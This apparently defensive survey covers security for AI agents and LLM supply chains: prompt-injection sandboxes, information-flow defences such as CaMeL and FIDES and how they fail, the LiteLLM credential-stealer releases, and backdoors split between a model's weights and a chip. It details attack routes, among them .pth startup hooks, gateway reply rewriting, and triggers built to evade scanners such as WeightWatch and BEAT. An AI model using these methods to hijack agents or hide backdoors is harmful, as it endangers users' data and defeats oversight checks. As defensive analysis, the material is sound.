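Strict limits can make an agent nearly useless. Kim and colleagues compared three sandboxes on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, and on 19 attacks built from those tasks. They assumed the worst case, that an attacker dictates everything the model writes after it reads the text the attacker planted. They also tested 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol and couldn't ask anyone for approval.

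| Sandbox | Successful attacks | Office task runs completed | Terminal-Bench runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax: permits everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard: protects important settings files and permits common websites | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict: permits no file changes and only software package sites | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |

The standard sandbox failed three times, each time to the same attack. The agent wrote a settings file that the code editor VS Code uses to define commands. The agent's code never broke out of the sandbox, but it left the file in a shared project folder, where a program on the host could later run the commands. Developers should therefore treat files that come out of a sandbox as untrusted too.

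### A data-analysis assistant under three kinds of isolation

NVIDIA's team used a prompt injection to take over a data-analysis system that passed generated code to `exec`. A shop might use a similar assistant. An employee uploads a spreadsheet of customers and asks for a chart of sales by region. The model writes a Python program, and the application runs it and displays the chart. The program could also contain an attacker's commands.

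| What the attacker wants | No isolation: exec inside the application | Container with network access and a database key | Virtual machine with no network and no keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the spreadsheet | Possible | Possible | No direct route out |
| Steal keys | Every key the application holds | The database key | Nothing to steal |
| Change company records | Possible, with the application's permissions | Possible, as far as the database key permits | Not possible |
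| Read other users' files | Possible if the application can | Only files the developer has shared with the container | Only if the developer reuses the machine for several users |
| Control the host | Already has the application's account, and could try to gain more | Needs a flaw in the kernel or the container software | Needs a flaw in the virtualisation software or the processor |
| Produce a false chart | Possible | Possible | Possible |

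An attacker can do most of the damage without escaping the container, by using the network connection and the database key. Moving the program to a virtual machine but leaving it the key and the connection would only make the host harder to take over. Removing both from the container would prevent most of the other harm, so a developer with limited time should do that first.

The virtual machine still has to return a result. If the application displays a web page that the program created, the page could run scripts in the employee's browser. If the program's printed output goes back to the model, it could contain customer data and an instruction to email that data to someone, which the model could follow if it has an email tool outside the virtual machine. The application can reduce these risks by accepting only an image of limited size. It should delete the machine after each request, and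 limit running time and memory so that a malicious program can't tie up the host.

This protection doesn't depend on where the malicious code came from, so it also works against a Trojan in the model, but it can't ensure that the chart is correct.

### Tracking where data came from

The email to the false supplier was harmful because the address came from a document that an attacker could edit. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, track where data comes from. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planner decides what to do but doesn't read untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools.

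Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL. Suppose a user asks it to find Priya's address in some meeting notes and send her the July report:

1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts an address and sends the report there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable, without showing them to the planner.
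3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The address keeps a record that it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. If the address doesn't belong to someone who may read the report, it stops.

An instruction in the notes to forward the whole inbox would have no effect, because the planner's program has no such step. A false address for Priya could reach the final check, which is meant to catch it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what these tags prevent.

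*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one step at a time. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. A summary of several documents may be read only by people who may read all of them. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

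Policies use these labels in two main rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted text has influenced the planner's decision. Data can leave only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. A developer can require either rule or both, depending on the tool.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted, and the first rule then blocks later payments. The planner can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

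### How much security costs in completed tasks

Both teams used AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. In Costa and colleagues' test, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. None succeeded with FIDES and its policies. Hiding text in variables without enforcing the policies still allowed 21 attacks to succeed, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions in it.

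The protection prevented many legitimate tasks:

| Tasks completed with no attack | Undefended agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

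The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't have a list of future attacks, so they could easily mark a dangerous field as trusted.

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but its results vary greatly with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints figures from the original CaMeL paper showing that, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL let one of 963 attacks succeed and completed 74.3% of travel tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stopped every attack but completed only 1.4% of travel tasks.

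CaMeL's reduction in task completion has shrunk as models have improved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents on professional tasks. Across five models, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost only 13.4 points.

Strong models may still need this protection, even if they resist known attacks. In the same paper's security test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 fell for only 1.5%. But these were fixed attacks from a known benchmark, and resisting them doesn't guarantee that a model will resist new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

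Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair. In practice, undefended agents ask a person to approve risky actions, whereas tests of CaMeL and FIDES counted a task as failed if it needed approval. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when planning. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to approve the email once instead of approving each job. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

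Fewer permission requests could make each one more useful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

Kim and colleagues' system, FLOWSH, applies the same kind of labels to command-line programs. It records which files and servers a command reads from, holds back the command's file changes until they pass a check, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. With no one to approve blocked actions, FLOWSH stopped all 40 attacks and completed 58.8% of office task runs and 61.8% of Terminal-Bench runs. The strict sandbox was equally secure but completed far fewer runs. When someone could approve blocked actions, FLOWSH completed 88.2% of office task runs and needed 1.2 approvals per run. The lax sandbox needed 6.7, because it required approval for every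 action it couldn't guarantee was safe. However, the approver was simulated and never made a mistake. FLOWSH also took 17% to 34% longer than the lax sandbox.

### What still gets through

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically that, in a system of this kind, changing data labeled untrusted can't affect any value the system accepts as trusted. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the labels, and real systems also have weaknesses that such a formal model doesn't include.

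CaMeL has a weakness when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents their own copies of CaMeL, all using GPT-5.2. An attacker had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinator asked one agent for information about the applicants, then told another to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's message contained the summary, including the planted instruction. The receiving agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

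The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. In their main test, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and 0% with the fix.

An attacker can also choose between steps that the planner has already allowed. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it includes steps for many possibilities, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. A fake banner in an advertisement can then send the agent to a malicious website without adding a step to the plan. The design also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

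A program's behaviour can also leak information. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reveals a secret number by repeating a harmless request that many times. None of the requests contains the number, but anyone who counts them can learn it. Limiting or combining repeated requests would help.

### If the planner itself is a Trojan

CaMeL and FIDES trust the planner. Kolluri and colleagues state that their own work and earlier systems of this kind make this assumption.

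A Trojan in the quarantined model would do limited damage, because both designs already assume that an attacker may have influenced what it writes. It could still give a false summary. A Trojan in the planner would be more dangerous. Hiding documents from the planner also hides any triggers in them, but the user's request may contain one. In the adapter experiment by Dong and colleagues, an ordinary request to install a code editor activated the Trojan. Once triggered, the planner would write a harmful plan in a context that the system treats as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for both roles in their tests, and in such a system one Trojan would affect both.

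The rule about who may receive data could still help, because it doesn't depend on the planner's intentions. However, Kolluri and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use a common exception, which permits data to leave if

the context is trusted, or R ⊆ S.

A Trojaned planner can exploit the first condition. Kim and colleagues suggest removing that condition to protect against backdoors, so that data can go only to people who are allowed to read it. They expect the change to require more approvals and reduce what the agent can do alone, but they didn't test it.

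Some newer designs don't trust the planner at all. *CONTINUITY* (2026) excludes it from the trusted computing base and treats each action it proposes as data until a separate program has checked it. Odersky and colleagues go further and assume that the main model may be working for an attacker. Their system, TACIT, makes the agent write programs in a restricted form of Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The program receives secret files in a wrapper and can transform their contents only with functions that can't print, write files or use the network. A second model, which the developer trusts, can summarise a secret. The summary stays wrapped, and the user sees it on screen while the agent sees only asterisks.

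TACIT leaked no secrets in 131 trials with each of two models. The trials included prompt injections and direct requests for secret keys. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Neither model contained a Trojan, but the protection comes from the compiler's rules, so it should work the same way against a model that did.

TACIT protects secrets better than it protects everything else. A Trojaned agent could still give wrong answers or damage any file it has permission to change. The compiler can't control other programs that the developer lets the agent start, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. The developer also has to trust the compiler, TACIT's library and the software that runs the checked program. A poisoned library that any of them depends on could undo the protection.

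## What happens when the software around the model is the Trojan?

The attacker gains access to everything the software can reach, and the model can keep working normally. This happened to users of LiteLLM, a gateway that many applications use to send requests to model providers. On 21 October 2026, in the project's second compromise in seven months, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a version that stole keys and passwords from the machines it ran on.

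### A key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' final account, which replaced several theories they had published during the investigation. On 27 May, the project accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys that needed revoking, but they never revoked the master key.

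The tool's agents proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the tool needed an access token. It had an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub organisation, rather than a limited one made for the purpose. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to get into the tool and take this token, which gave them an owner's access to every repository in the organisation. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed two-factor login, so the attacker didn't need a second factor, even for sensitive changes.

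The attacker then collected more identities by adding scripts to internal repositories. A build system gives its scripts the secrets they need, such as keys for publishing software, and the attacker's scripts copied these secrets out. This gave the attacker the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker first proposed a change there but couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the rules. The altered pipeline took its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

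Until that week, every release had needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The project had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could now start and approve a release. Despite its timing, this change mattered less than the unrevoked key and the unrestricted token. Wang argues that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, and probably used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs.

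The project had improved its defences after the March compromise. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, lists the separate release repository, signatures on Docker images, and a PyPI setup that accepts releases from an approved pipeline rather than from anyone with a password. These measures make it harder for an outsider to publish a fake package. In October, the attacker controlled what the genuine pipeline built, so the signature was valid but showed only where the package had come from.

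### Less than two hours on PyPI

The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California). The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images, which bundle LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, took until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

Many of those affected probably didn't choose to upgrade. Python's installer, pip, normally fetches the newest version unless the developer specifies another. Markovic (2026) reports in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that the Docker labels pointing to the malicious images included `latest`. A server set to fetch the image with that label could have received the Trojan automatically when it restarted.

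Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That figure includes downloads by mirrors and build caches, as Park notes, so it isn't a count of victims. A mirror copies new releases for others to download and doesn't need to run them. An automated build system may reinstall the same package for every test, so one company could account for hundreds of downloads. On a machine without internet access, the stealer could run but couldn't send anything out.

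The figure could also undercount the victims. It comes from PyPI statistics, so it leaves out the Docker images, and a company with its own mirror might download the package once and install it on many machines.

Comparing the figure with LiteLLM's normal traffic gives some idea of how many downloads avoided the Trojan. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reported three million downloads a day in March. At that rate, PyPI would have served about 217,000 copies of LiteLLM during the 104 minutes when the Trojan was available. If the October rate was similar, more than three quarters of the downloads were probably of other versions, most likely because developers had told pip which version to install.

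At least some of the theft succeeded. According to Martin, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to find out which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but that is weak evidence that the attack was small, since victims may not know they were breached or may prefer not to announce it.

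### How the code ran in programs that didn't use LiteLLM

A library's code normally runs only when a program imports the library. The October Trojan got around this with startup hooks, which Python processes every time it starts, and which Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. Installing version 1.107.0 added three files to the folder where Python keeps its libraries, as Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. They worked as follows:

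1. Someone starts any Python program that uses that folder.
2. Before running the program, Python reads every file in the folder whose name ends in `.pth`. These files usually list other places to look for libraries, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import", as StepSecurity explains.
3. The Trojan's `.pth` file contains one such line, which loads the credential stealer.
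4. Python then looks for a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which administrators can use for local settings. The Trojan's version starts a background process on Linux and macOS. Every hour, this process runs the stealer again and fetches more code from the attacker.

A developer could therefore install LiteLLM for one experiment, never use it, and still run the stealer whenever they started an unrelated Python script. Pip is also a Python program, so using it to check which version of LiteLLM was installed would run the stealer again. Cornelißen recommends searching for the malicious files without starting Python.

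Developers often give each project its own Python environment with a separate library folder, so programs in other environments wouldn't have loaded the hooks. Their secrets were still in danger. Park reports that the stealer looked across the machine for SSH keys, browser passwords and cloud credentials, and read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect. It encrypted what it took before sending it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. A company that had recorded its network traffic could see that data had left, but couldn't decrypt it to learn what it had lost.

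Reading LiteLLM's public source code wouldn't have revealed the Trojan, because the malicious files were only in the attacker's repository. Reading source code also wouldn't have exposed Karger and Schell's rigged compiler, which produced a harmful program from clean source code. Singh found one suspicious line in the released package's build settings, and found that the package didn't match the public source code labelled version 1.107.0. A mismatch alone might not have alarmed anyone, because LiteLLM's genuine releases also contained small edits made during publication.

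### Why attackers want a gateway

Most of the stealer would have been useful in any popular package, but one part was specific to LiteLLM. Park reports that if the stealer found the login details for the gateway's database, it copied the tables holding the keys to every model provider the gateway uses. An attacker who breaks into one application usually gets that application's keys, whereas a gateway may hold the keys for a whole company.

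The gateway also handles every prompt and reply that passes through it, and can connect models to outside tools (Shriki, *Off Guard*, 2026). The prompts may include customer records, source code or confidential documents. LiteLLM is a particularly attractive target because many organisations use it. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) found it in 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data.

This concentration has advantages too. A company with a gateway can keep its provider keys in one place and give each application a replacement key with its own spending limit, instead of copying the real keys into a dozen applications, any of which could leak them. The company has fewer places to protect, but a breach of the gateway is much worse than a breach of one application. Cornelißen thinks that running your own gateway is often better for privacy than sending requests through yet another company,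 and the October attack doesn't change that.

The advantages depend on operators securing the gateway, and many don't. Shriki's team at Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the public internet. Anyone could get into about 295 of them (9.6%) with the default master key or no key at all.

How a developer installs LiteLLM also affects what a Trojan can reach. LiteLLM comes as both a library and a separate server. A Trojan in the library would have all the application's privileges. If LiteLLM ran as a server on its own machine, the same Trojan would have the server's keys and traffic but not the application's files. The server also needs to contact only a few known addresses, such as those of its model providers and database. Blocking all others would have stopped the October stealer from sending data to its look-alike address.

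### The March compromise

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known vulnerabilities. The group had poisoned a version of Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the group used the scanner to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Trend Micro concludes that a security scanner in a build system has the same access as the tools that release the software.

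TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM 13 minutes apart. The first hid its code in one of the package's own files, so the code ran only when a program imported that file. The second added a `.pth` file, so installing the package was enough to trigger the code, as Willison (2026) wrote in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. The attackers then used a hijacked account to close a public warning on GitHub, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

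| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A poisoned security scanner in the build system | A published master key that remained valid |
| Who published the release | The attacker, with stolen PyPI credentials | LiteLLM's own pipeline, on the attacker's instructions |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About three hours | About one hour and 45 minutes |
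| When the code ran | On import in 1.82.7, at every Python start in 1.82.8 | At every Python start |
| Evidence of its reach | Stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads |

The evidence for March is better because researchers later obtained some of the stolen data. The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Hudson Rock based this link on 118,829 sets of data taken from automated build machines. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines.

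These numbers are a better estimate of victims than downloads are, but they are still uncertain. For example, a company's domain could appear in the stolen data because a supplier's build machine had an account with that company, and some of the stolen keys may have expired. Nobody has published comparable data for October, so it's unclear which attack did more harm.

### An email tool that copied every message

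An attacker may not have to break into anything to distribute a poisoned agent tool, because anyone can publish a tool. For example, the package postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark, but it didn't come from Postmark. The security company Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions worked as expected, and that version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled.

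This is a Code Trojan like the text editor Anderson imagined in 1972, which secretly copied its users' files. The tool had no trigger and did its advertised job. The model chose the right tool and supplied the right recipient. A check on the model's request would have found nothing wrong, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards.

A sandbox would also have had trouble catching the change, because the tool needed permission to contact Postmark and sent the extra copies through the same service as the genuine emails. A developer could have caught it by reading the new version's code or inspecting the messages that Postmark received. A developer who tested an early version and then accepted updates automatically would have missed it.

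Tools from a genuine publisher can also become Trojans. In the campaign that led to the March attack on LiteLLM, TeamPCP also compromised extensions from the security company Checkmarx on OpenVSX, a site for code-editor add-ons. Checking the publisher's name would have exposed postmark-mcp as unofficial, but it wouldn't have caught the compromised Checkmarx extensions.

### Flaws that nobody planted

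An accidental flaw can give an attacker the same control as a Trojan. On 13 October 2026, eight days before the second LiteLLM attack, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in the gateway. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. According to *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026), anyone with an account, even a read-only one, could use it to read files on the server, lock out the administrators, and make the gateway download and run code. The second, CVE-2026-59823, let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and collect the provider keys attached to them.

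Palmer quotes an outside expert who called these "familiar application security failures". Version 1.83.9 had fixed both, and LiteLLM had reached version 1.106.2 by the October attack, so a regularly updated gateway was no longer exposed to them. But attackers do exploit such flaws. Shriki describes another, CVE-2026-59822, in which LiteLLM accepted any made-up token as a valid login to the part of the gateway that connects to tools. Wiz saw attackers use it against decoy machines.

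Flaws like these are common in LLM software. In *SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Shenao Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed 529 reported vulnerabilities in 75 projects and placed 50.3% in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. Those in the model layer are also software flaws and don't necessarily involve bad weights. The percentages depend partly on where researchers have looked, and they don't measure how common Trojans are.

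Vulnerability databases can make a Trojan look like an ordinary bug. The March Trojan's entry, PYSEC-2026-2 (reproduced in Openwall, 2026), lists affected versions in the same format as an entry for a bug. Anyone who counts entries without reading them could mistake a deliberate attack for a programmer's error.

The distinction matters most when a new version comes out. Updating removes an accidental flaw that the developers have fixed, but it is also how people installed the October Trojan. After the attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.106.2 or another earlier, unaffected version. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) listed a critical flaw that lets someone without an account read files on a LiteLLM server. It affects every 1.106 version before 1.106.5, including 1.106.2. A developer who delayed updates could avoid the Trojan but would stay exposed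 to this flaw for longer.

The two kinds of problem also differ in which side starts the connection. To exploit Check Point's flaws, an attacker had to connect to the gateway and have an account on it, so keeping the gateway on a private network would have stopped most outsiders. The Trojan opened its own connection to the attacker, so a firewall that blocked only incoming connections wouldn't have helped.

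### Changing a reply after the model has written it

An attacker who controls a gateway can also take over machines where LiteLLM was never installed. *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Obsidian Security did this. The researchers had found three flaws that could give an ordinary account full control of the gateway. They used a built-in feature, meant for tasks such as logging, that lets an operator's code process each reply. When a developer's coding agent, Claude Code, sent a request to its model, the researchers' code replaced the model's answer with a false tool call. The agent acted on it, which opened a reverse shell on the developer's machine.

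LiteLLM had fixed those flaws in May, and Antipov reported no real attacks that used them. But a Trojan inside the gateway would already have the control that the researchers gained by exploiting them. Singh and Park describe the October Trojan stealing credentials and running downloaded code, but don't mention it altering any replies. The attacker could have added that ability through the hourly downloads.

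Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the gateway has to decrypt the application's request before forwarding it. A Trojan there can change the prompt on its way to the model or the reply on its way back. In the shop, it could change one digit of the order number in a tool call that cancels an order, and the application would receive what looks like an ordinary call.

A Trojan in the serving engine would have the same power over prompts and replies, and could also change individual tokens as the engine chose them.

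| Defence | What it does against a Trojan in the gateway or engine |
|---|---|
| Scanning the weights for a backdoor | Nothing, because the weights are clean |
| Filtering user messages in the application | Little, because the Trojan can change them afterwards |
| Separating a planner from untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Little by itself, because the Trojan can replace the planner's program |
| Checking tool arguments and permissions in the application | Blocks forbidden actions, but allows a harmful one that is valid |
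| Running the model's code in a sandbox | Limits what the altered code can reach |

The last two defences still help, but they have to run outside the process that contains the Trojan. An application that uses LiteLLM as a library can't rely on its own checks, because a Trojan in the library could switch them off.

A Trojan of this kind would also make an incident hard to investigate. If the shop's assistant cancelled the wrong order, the developers would probably find the false tool call in the gateway's logs and blame the model or a prompt injection. The model provider's record would contain a different reply, but the shop might not have access to that record, and would have little reason to ask for it while its developers seemed to have found the cause.

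## Can the chip be part of the Trojan?

Yes, although so far only researchers are known to have built such a Trojan for an AI model. A hardware Trojan is a harmful function deliberately hidden in a chip's circuits. In the newest attack on LLMs, the chip contains only half of the Trojan and the model's weights contain the rest. Each half seems harmless when tested alone.

### Who could alter a chip

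Several companies usually contribute to one chip. Some sell ready-made circuit designs, an integrator combines these into a complete design, and a factory makes the chip. A dishonest person at any of these stages could add a hidden circuit.

The access an attacker needs depends on the kind of chip. A factory builds an ASIC for one purpose, and nobody can change its circuits afterwards. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone attacking an ASIC works at the factory or a design company and can edit the design files. An FPGA's owner configures its circuits after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. An attacker who controls the software that generates the bitstream doesn't need access to the factory.

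Checking a design for hidden circuits is slow. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* that flaws introduced before manufacture can go unnoticed until the chip is in use, and that the standard checks still take a lot of manual work. They examined one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module passes configuration requests to other parts of the chip. It forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other was for an unused address.

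The researchers don't claim that this makes NVDLA exploitable, since the rest of a chip may filter requests before they reach the module. They had the full design but still couldn't tell from that module alone whether NVDLA was exploitable. Buyers of commercial accelerators normally have no design to examine.

### Splitting a backdoor between model and chip

A circuit that recognised a phrase and composed a reply by itself would have to be large, which would make it easier to find. HAMLOCK, an attack on image classifiers, avoids this by leaving the difficult work to the model:

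1. The attacker edits the weights so that up to three of the model's internal values become unusually high when an image contains the trigger, such as a red square.
2. A small circuit watches a few bits of those values.
3. When they cross a threshold, another circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer, so the model "sees" a cat.

On an unaltered chip, the edited model still classifies images with the red square correctly, because no circuit in it responds to the high values. On the altered chip, the attack succeeded every time on three standard sets of images: handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. The extra circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%.

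The circuit can also wait for conditions that a model can't easily detect, such as several months of operation. Amgain and colleagues point out that the resulting failure might look like a random hardware fault, so investigators might never suspect sabotage.

### Extending the attack to language models

Amgain, Paria and colleagues adapted the idea to LLMs in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (November 2026). They had to solve two problems. First, a trigger word can appear anywhere in a text and in many contexts, so its effect on the model's internal values varies. Second, raising one score can change a classifier's answer but can't make an LLM write a sensible paragraph.

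They first tried HAMLOCK's method of watching for one unusually high value. With a small edit to the weights, the circuit detected only 79% of triggers. A larger edit raised this to 98%, but a scanner called WeightWatch then caught 87.5% of the triggered prompts, up from 4.5%.

Their solution was to compare values with each other. Let h be the list of numbers that the model holds for the current token at one layer. The circuit detects the trigger if

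h[a₁] > h[b₁] and h[a₂] > h[b₂] and … and h[a_K] > h[b_K],

where K is at most 8 and the attacker chooses the pairs in advance. None of the numbers has to be unusual. The attacker looks for pairs that already tend to fall in this order when the trigger is present, then edits the weights slightly to make the pattern more reliable.

When every comparison holds, the circuit overwrites a few numbers later in the same calculation. The new values lie outside the range that ordinary text produces, so they can serve as a distinct signal. A second edit to the weights makes the model begin the attacker's reply when it receives this signal. The circuit supplies the signal at only one token, and the model then writes the rest of the reply itself, using the prompt for context.

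Splitting the work between the chip and the edited weights keeps the circuit small. The researchers tested a version in which the chip had to push the model towards refusing a request without edited weights. It succeeded about 82% of the time with 2,048 stored numbers and about 27% with 100. The password method overwrote only 10 numbers at each layer it targeted and succeeded every time in the same test.

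The result is a Behavioural Trojan spread over two components, because the altered circuit changes only what the model writes.

### How well the split attack worked

The researchers tried to make models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones that they would normally refuse. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the trigger was present.

| Model and attack | Original model | Edited model, honest chip | Edited model, altered chip |
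|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, refusal | 3.85% | 3.31% | 99.92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmful compliance | 3.35% | 3.14% | 82.39% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 3.39% | 9.40% | 99.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful compliance | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.97% |

The attack also worked on larger models, though less reliably. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it produced refusals 91.5% of the time and harmful compliance 78.2% of the time. The weakest result was 69.2% harmful compliance on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which complied 13.2% of the time even on a chip that wasn't part of the attack.

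The edits changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. But the altered chip sometimes reacted to prompts without the trigger. Qwen refused 5.09% of these prompts, compared with 1.70% on an unaltered chip. A customer could notice the difference by running the same ordinary prompts on both chips, though few customers have a second chip to compare.

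The trigger can be in the model's reply instead of the prompt. An accelerator can detect whether it is processing the user's words or the model's reply, so the attacker can make the circuit respond only to the reply. Suppose the trigger is "OpenAI" and a user asks for a good AI assistant. An input filter would find nothing suspicious in the prompt, but the model may mention OpenAI in its answer and set off the Trojan. In tests of this version, the models refused 99.7% and 99.9% of the time after writing the trigger.

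### Tests that examine only half of the attack

Amgain and colleagues tested nine defences against backdoored models, and eight of them largely failed. Microsoft's scanner, which tries to recover a trigger from a model's weights, never found it. This isn't surprising, because the scanner works only if the trigger changes the model's behaviour, which it doesn't do on an uncompromised chip.

WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in tests on an ordinary backdoor made by editing weights. It flagged 2.5% to 13.5% of triggered prompts in the split attack, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Retraining the model with a method called CROW didn't remove the Trojan, and the attack still succeeded 84% to 96% of the time on the altered chip.

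Once the model is on the chip, the customer may no longer be able to read the weights, but can still test the complete system through its inputs and outputs. BEAT, a defence that works this way, adds a harmful request to the start of each prompt and checks whether the model's usual refusal changes. When the malicious reply began immediately, BEAT detected more than 90% of triggered prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

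The researchers then made the Trojan wait for 32 tokens before changing the reply. BEAT's detection rate fell to between 5% and 12%, and letting it read more of the reply didn't help. BEAT also works only against Trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests, because it needs a standard refusal for comparison.

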